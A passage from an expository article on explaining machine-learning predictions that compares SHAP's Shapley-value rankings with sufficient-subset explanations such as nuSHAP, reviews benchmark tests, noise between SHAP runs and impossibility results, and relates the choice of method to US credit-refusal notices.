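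In this game, the critics' requirement follows from Shapley's null-player axiom, because the irrelevant features are exactly the null players. The scores also stay the same if we renumber the model's outputs, as long as no other output gets the same number as the one being explained. But a feature gets no credit for making a prediction more likely without guaranteeing it, and the scores can't show that a feature counted against the outcome.

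The new scores are also harder to compute. For one class of logic circuits, a fast algorithm exists for the usual Shapley values, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard. A feature is irrelevant exactly when its new score is 0, so a fast algorithm for the scores would also be a fast way to decide which features are relevant, and that problem is already NP-complete for these circuits.

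The repair doesn't make the top-k set the best set of size k either. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job and either payslips or an employer's letter, or who owns property and has either a deed or a valuation. An applicant has all six. The repaired scores are 0.3 each for the job and the property and 0.1 for each document. The top two features are therefore the job and the property, which don't guarantee approval without a document, whereas the job and payslips do. With the all-or-nothing v, the sufficiency gap is 0 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2 and 0 from k = 3 onwards.

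### Testing sufficiency on a sample

For large models, checking every possible input is impractical. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore built nuSHAP, which checks sufficiency on a sample of cases whose predictions are known. It uses permutation sampling with the all-or-nothing v. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled case that matches the explained case on those features has the same prediction. A feature's score is the share of random orders in which adding it first makes the set sufficient.

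Each check takes time proportional to the number of sampled cases times the number of features in the set. In the experiments below, the researchers drew enough orders to keep the error in each score within 0.0015 with 98.5% probability.

This limit covers only the random choice of orders, and a missing case can cause a worse error. Suppose the sample for the first loan applicant includes every combination except low income, low savings and no past default. The model would refuse such a person, but without that case, a clean record looks sufficient by itself. nuSHAP would then give income and the clean record 1/2 each and savings 0, although savings are relevant. The critics found this same error in SHAP. They acknowledge that the explanations fit the sample and may not fully match the model, yet they also describe nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead, which is true only for relevance within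 the sample.

### The comparison on 11 datasets

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets, with 50 cases each, and on 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones.

They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap (RBO), which combines the overlap of two lists at several lengths and gives the shortest lists the most weight. A setting called persistence controls how quickly the weights fall. With a persistence of 0.5 and a maximum length of 5, the formula is

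RBO = 1/2 × overlap(1) + 1/4 × overlap(2) + 1/8 × overlap(3) + 1/16 × overlap(4) + 1/32 × overlap(5)

where overlap(k) is the share of features that the two top-k sets have in common. If two lists match perfectly, every overlap is 1 and the total is 31/32, or about 0.97. The iris dataset has only four features, so the sum stops at the fourth term and a perfect match scores about 0.94.

RBO can't reach 1 with these settings, though the researchers call it surprising that it never did. The highest value was 0.94 for iris and 0.97 for corral and mux6, so SHAP and nuSHAP matched perfectly in at least one case on each of these three datasets.

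The table adds the average RBO for two random lists, calculated from the expected overlap of k/n.

| Dataset | Type of model | Features (n) | Random lists | Signed SHAP | Absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
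| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools' scores fits MNIST but not the other datasets. Agreement was close to the maximum on iris, and higher than random lists would produce on all ten tabular datasets. It was still low on several of them, so a user who looks only at the top few features would often get different answers from the two tools.

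The results for corral and mux6 are the most informative. Each has six binary features, so there are only 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained almost all of them. nuSHAP's test was therefore close to true logical sufficiency, and SHAP used its exact method. The averages of about 0.5 and 0.7 are good evidence that the two versions of v rank features differently even when there is little sampling error. For MNIST, nuSHAP used about 2,900 sampled images to test subsets of 784 pixels. A subset can pass that test because the sample lacks a counterexample, so the complete disagreement may be due as much to the sample as to SHAP.

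None of these figures measures how often SHAP is wrong, because SHAP and nuSHAP calculate Shapley values for different games. The researchers treat nuSHAP's ranking as correct and conclude that SHAP misled in almost all tests. Camburu and colleagues, by contrast, consider both Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets valid aims for an explanation.

The table also can't show whether disagreement grows with explanation length. Agreement tends to be lower on datasets with more features, but the number of features, n, is different from the explanation length, k. The type of model also varies by dataset, and spambase, with 57 features, shows more agreement than adult, with 14.

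RBO combines the overlap at lengths k = 1 to 5 into one score, with more than half the weight on k = 1. Two lists with the same top five features score only 0.47 if the first two are swapped, while two lists that share only their first feature score 0.69. Reporting the overlap separately for each k, on the same dataset and model, would show at which lengths the rankings differ.

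## What can benchmark comparisons settle when no correct explanation is known?

To compare SHAP with nuSHAP, Marques-Silva and colleagues used nuSHAP's ranking as the reference. Researchers use "ground truth" for three different kinds of reference. The first is the process that produced the data. For example, people may repay loans when their jobs are secure. The second is what the trained model computes. If no application form asks about job security, the model may rely on the applicant's postcode instead, and an explanation that names the postcode is right about the model but wrong about repayment. The third is the explanation that a user should get.

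Knowing the model completely doesn't settle which explanation a user should get. For the lending model that approves "I or (S and D)", we know the formula and all eight outputs. We can check whether a tool has calculated income's Shapley value correctly (5/24) and whether income alone guarantees approval (it does), but we can't determine from the formula which of these facts to tell the applicant.

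Camburu and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their film and beer reviews. They let users choose the kind of explanation and ask researchers to state which kind each method aims to provide. Zhou and Shah consider it ill-posed to ask whether an explanation is correct, because nobody has access to a neural network's true reasoning, but the review models show that even such access wouldn't settle the question. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. However, once someone has specified what a tool should compute, a benchmark can reveal errors such as poor estimates of Shapley values.

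### Every score has its own winner

Many benchmarks score a ranking by its insertion curve. We start with no features, add them in ranked order and record the model's output at each length. The area under the curve is the average of v over the top-k sets for all k, so a ranking scores well if its sufficiency gaps are small. For a deletion curve, we remove the top-ranked features first, and a good ranking makes the output fall quickly.

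Zhou and Shah tested their direct search for the best-scoring ranking on a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the drop in the model's confidence, averaged over all lengths.

| Ranking | Loss with only the top words kept (lower is better) | Loss with the top words removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.020 | 0.740 |
| LIME | 0.033 | 0.682 |
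| SHAP | 0.034 | 0.612 |
| Random | 0.212 | 0.218 |

When only the top words were kept, SHAP's ranking lost 0.014 more than the ranking found by search. This small difference is a rough estimate of SHAP's average sufficiency gap. The gap could be larger at some lengths, and a better ranking for sufficiency alone may exist, because the search optimized sufficiency together with the other metric.

The searched rankings also did well on average on several measures that the search hadn't optimized, which suggests that the search wasn't merely exploiting the score. But Zhou and Shah point out that every method comes first on some measure, because we can always score explanations by how close they are to that method's own.

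Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to rank the pixels of photographs to optimize the insertion and deletion curves. On 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers, the network's average score (insertion area minus deletion area) was 0.494, compared with 0.343 for the Shapley-based GradSHAP. It ranked fifth on one classifier, so training for a score doesn't guarantee the best score on new images.

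Two of the competing methods select a set of pixels without ranking them. Møller and colleagues warn that this may bias the comparison, because an insertion curve requires a ranking of all the pixels.

Shapley values do best on a different test. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, remove a random set of features and compare the sum of those features' scores with the actual change in the output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. They prove that Shapley values minimize it if we draw the sets with the same weights as KernelSHAP. Which scores minimize infidelity depends on how we change the features. If we remove one feature at a time, the best score for each feature is the resulting change in output, and if we change one feature by a tiny amount, the best score is the gradient.

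The choice of test can reverse the result, as with the earlier applicant who has three identical agency reports. Whichever report we learn first adds 0.45, and the other two add nothing. Shapley values give each report 0.15, while an alternative explanation gives one report 0.45 and the other two 0. The two explanations agree on the scores of the other four features.

| Scores for the three reports | Average v for k = 1 to 7 (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
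|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.034 |
| 0.45, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0.062 |

The alternative has the higher average v because its ranking leaves the duplicate reports until last. Infidelity, which squares the errors, favors Shapley values. Removing one or two reports leaves the output unchanged because another copy remains, but Shapley values predict a drop of 0.15 or 0.30, respectively. The alternative correctly predicts no change if the removed reports all have scores of 0, but it predicts a drop of 0.45 if they include the report with all the credit. The two explanations' errors are equally large on average, but squaring gives more weight to the alternative's occasional large errors.

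*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) found that Shapley values were the most faithful explanations on smaller datasets. Its test removes randomly chosen features and correlates their average score with the model's output. The result is evidence that Shapley values summarize the effects of many feature sets well, but not that the top k features form a good short explanation.

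### Planted features

Researchers can also generate artificial data in which only a few planted features affect the outcome, train a model on it, and check whether an explanation finds those features. The papers that introduced L2X and INVASE used such data to compare their methods with Shapley-based ones. Camburu and colleagues note that the planted features are the right answer for both kinds of explanation on these datasets, although neither paper mentions this.

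Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two planted features is 1, and eight other features are noise. If the model has learned this rule and predicts 1, each planted feature has a Shapley value of 1/4 and the only minimal sufficient subset contains both. A tool that picks a noise feature fails by either standard. The test can therefore expose bad tools, but it can't show which kind of explanation is better.

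Now suppose the outcome is 1 when either planted feature is 1, and both are 1 in the case being explained. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/8, but either is sufficient by itself. If the answer key lists both features, a correct one-feature explanation gets only half credit. If the key requires a minimal sufficient subset, a Shapley explanation that lists both features is marked wrong. The data can now separate the two methods, but which one scores higher depends on the key the researcher wrote.

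The test also assumes that the model learned the planted rule. If a noise feature happens to match a planted one in the training data, the model may use it, and an explanation that accurately reports this will get a lower score.

### Unrealistic inputs and retrained models

Insertion and deletion tests run the model on inputs with features missing, such as a photograph with half its pixels set to zero. These inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues found with shortened texts that the model's response to such inputs can depend on chance factors in training. A low score may mean that the explanation includes the wrong features or that the model behaves erratically on incomplete inputs.

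How we fill in missing features also affects the score. For one image classifier, Møller and colleagues' method scored 0.466 when missing pixels were set to zero and 0.261 when they were blurred. It still beat the two other methods compared under every way of filling in pixels. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to this choice. A benchmark therefore needs to show that the top-ranked method stays first when missing features are filled in differently.

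One way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to remove the top-ranked features from all the training data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. But this tests a different model. The earlier lender, for example, approves everyone with a high income and ignores savings. Suppose half the applicants have high incomes, and savings match income in 80% of cases. If we remove income and retrain, the new model can use savings to reproduce 80% of the decisions. Accuracy falls by only 20 percentage points, although income was the only feature the original model used. Retraining measures how much information about the outcome remains in the data's other features.

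### What people can do with an explanation

A user study can test explanations without knowing the correct one if its task has answers that researchers can check. In Ribeiro and colleagues' study, participants predicted a model's output on new cases, so the researchers could check each prediction by running the model. Zhou and Shah favor this kind of evidence and recommend judging explanations by demonstrable usefulness.

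The result applies only to the task and the people tested. A participant asked whether the first loan applicant would still be approved with low savings needs to know that income is sufficient. The same participant needs a score to say how much the savings raised the expected approval rate. A study that set only one of these tasks would favor one kind of explanation. Camburu and colleagues propose studying how much users benefit from each kind and from the two together.

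### Why scores can fail to predict nearby changes

Some questions about a model have answers that anyone can check. Would a higher income raise this applicant's score? Does a watermark on an X-ray affect the diagnosis? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that Shapley values and similar scores can be no better than guessing at such questions. Their theorem has three conditions:

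- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction under the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get in a model containing only its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the neighborhood we are asking about.
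- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behavior inside the neighborhood, it must include every model that behaves that way there and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Suppose we want to use the scores to tell two local behaviors apart, such as "rising" and "falling". For any rule, take its lowest success rate on models with the first behavior and its lowest on models with the second. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, so no rule has a higher total than a coin toss, which gives 1/2 for each.

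Two models whose only feature is income show why. Income runs from 0 to 10, the applicant's income is 5 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs the income. Model B's output rises steadily from 0 to 6 as income goes from 0 to 4, then falls by 1 for each further unit of income. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 5 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income a score of 5 in both. But raising the applicant's income to 6 raises model A's output to 6 and lowers model B's to 4.

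The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't imply that users will be wrong half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for a family of simple polynomials with one random coefficient. In that family, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then ran experiments with neural networks on eight standard datasets. To measure how the model actually responds to a feature, they moved that feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the model each time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

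The theorem covers only complete and linear attribution methods. Conditional Shapley values aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated, since they can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. For the methods it covers, the theorem concerns what we can infer from their scores and doesn't show that the scores are wrong as averages of v. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

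Sufficient subsets also fall outside the theorem. If a set of features is logically sufficient, changing any feature outside it can't change the prediction while the values inside it stay fixed, which answers one of the local questions with certainty. But the explanation doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature inside the set. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can outperform more complex attribution methods.

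### The noise floor

Before comparing SHAP with another method, we need to know how much SHAP's explanations of the same prediction vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* ran KernelSHAP five times on each prediction, with a new random sample of 100 reference cases each time. The table shows the results for a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Features | Top feature changed at least once in five runs | Top feature differed between two runs | Top three differed between two runs |
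|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 16 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

"Top three differed" means that the two sets were not identical, ignoring order. In one extreme case, where the model was 94% confident that a German applicant was a bad risk, one run gave the loan amount, existing loans and loan duration as the top three features, while another gave savings, checking account status and credit history. The typical German case was much more stable, with three features appearing in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

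This noise can increase with k. On the German data, averaged over four ways of choosing reference cases, two SHAP runs gave different top-k sets in 14% of comparisons at k = 2, 26% at k = 3, 36% at k = 4 and 46% at k = 5. Someone who compared one SHAP run with a sufficient subset could mistake this increase for a growing difference between the methods. But the noise doesn't always increase with k. On Give Me Some Credit, with random reference cases, the figures were 43%, 53% and 49% at k = 1, 2 and 3.

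Using more reference cases reduces the disagreement. With 1,600 of them, the top three features on Give Me Some Credit differed in 19% of comparisons instead of 49%. On the diabetes data, using the whole training set removed the disagreement almost entirely. On the German data, disagreement of 9% to 13% remained with most sampling methods, because 16 features have 65,536 coalitions and KernelSHAP sampled only 1,024.

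Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. One option in SHAP replaces the reference cases with a few weighted cluster centers, which greatly reduces the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features under this option differed from those based on the full training set in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random reference cases. The cluster centers define a different value function v, so SHAP consistently computed scores for that function instead of the one defined by the full training set.

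The choice of model also affects SHAP rankings. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The models had similar average accuracies, from 79% to 83%. On cases where all five predicted the same class, SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.68 between pairs of tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. Across 20 of the datasets, at least one of the top three features differed in 77% of comparisons.

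The evidence in Thackshanaramana's study is too weak to establish its conclusion that the type of model drives this disagreement. The study used Tree SHAP for the ensembles and KernelSHAP for the regression, and the two methods can fill in missing features differently. In its most controlled test, two boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds produced identical rankings, but with the software's default settings the seed has no effect, so this compares a model with itself. In another test, neural networks agreed with one another (0.55) only slightly more than tree models agreed with linear models (0.53).

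The study shows that models with similar accuracy can have different SHAP attributions. Models can reach the same prediction through different calculations, so this isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP. A benchmark must therefore apply both kinds of explanation to the same trained model.

### A fair comparison across k

To test whether the disagreement between Shapley values and sufficient subsets grows with k, a study could proceed as follows:

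1. Choose one trained model, one output and one v, and use the same reference cases for both methods. For a yes-or-no decision, code the explained outcome as 1 and rank features by signed score.
2. Start with models that have few features and calculate v for every coalition. With 10 features and 100 reference cases, this takes 102,400 model runs per prediction. The Shapley values, the best subset of each size and all the sufficient subsets then follow from the same table of values.
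3. Plot the sufficiency gap for every k from 1 to n. Also report how many predictions have a growing gap at each step, because a few large gaps can raise the average.
4. Plot the overlap relative to the k/n expected by chance.
5. List all the tied best subsets and all the minimal sufficient subsets, and give the lowest and highest overlap. Otherwise, the result may depend on which set the software happened to return.
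6. Repeat everything with new reference cases. Choose the best subsets with one sample and measure their v with another, so that lucky estimates don't inflate the gap.
7. Repeat the study with other types of model and other ways of filling in missing features.

Growth in the gap counts as evidence only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs. The study should also state the range of k over which the gap grows, since the gap must return to 0 at k = n.

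Including the best single ranking as a third method would help, because some of the gap may come from using any single ranking. Møller and colleagues prove that one ranking can be best at every length if each best subset contains the previous one, but they concede that this is unrealistic for many models.

Watson and colleagues' LENS curves come closest to this design, but they don't use separate reference cases to test the winning subsets. Exact calculation is impossible for larger models, so researchers would have to sample coalitions and search for good subsets. They could first compare these approximations with exact results on small models.

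This protocol can measure how much v a user loses by following the Shapley ranking, but it can't show that v is what the user should care about.

### Choosing by purpose

Shapley values suit a user who wants to divide a score among features. If an applicant's credit score is 80 points below average, the features' Shapley values add up to that 80-point difference. A lender that wants to state which conditions guarantee approval needs a logically sufficient subset. If the guarantee is only probabilistic, the lender should also give the probability and the population it applies to.

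US credit refusals involve both purposes. In its official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advises lenders against giving more than four reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to list up to four key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. For these notices, the disagreement at k = 4 matters much more than the disagreement at k = 10.

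The interpretation allows several ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If the score is a sum of points, these are the factors with the most negative Shapley values under marginal draws. Another is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, which makes those people the reference cases. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

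Some lenders automatically refuse any applicant who has, for example, declared bankruptcy, which makes bankruptcy a sufficient subset with one member. The interpretation requires these lenders to disclose that specific factor.

Overlapping features make it harder to choose which features fill the four places. If three agency reports record the same missed payment, they could take up three of the four places in a Shapley ranking, whereas a search for the best four features would select only one of them. But the interpretation also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, and it has no rule for duplicates. Grouping the three reports into one feature before calculating the scores would avoid the problem.

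The reasons need not tell applicants how to get approved next time. The interpretation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the model's results on changed versions of the application.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a person's sex can't rely on either kind of explanation alone. A Shapley value of 0 may result from contributions that cancel out, and a sufficient subset may leave sex out because other features already settle the decision. A more direct test is to change only the recorded sex and run the model again. If any decision changes, the model uses the feature, but it may still use it even if no decision in the sample changes.

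The auditor must also test the model the lender uses. In Thackshanaramana's example from census income data, sex consistently ranked among the main features for logistic regression but not for a boosted-tree model, even for people both models put in the same income class. If the model ignores sex but uses a closely related feature, changing the recorded sex won't change the model's output. Conditional Shapley values may then give sex a non-zero score, which is misleading about the model's formula but useful to an auditor looking for indirect discrimination.
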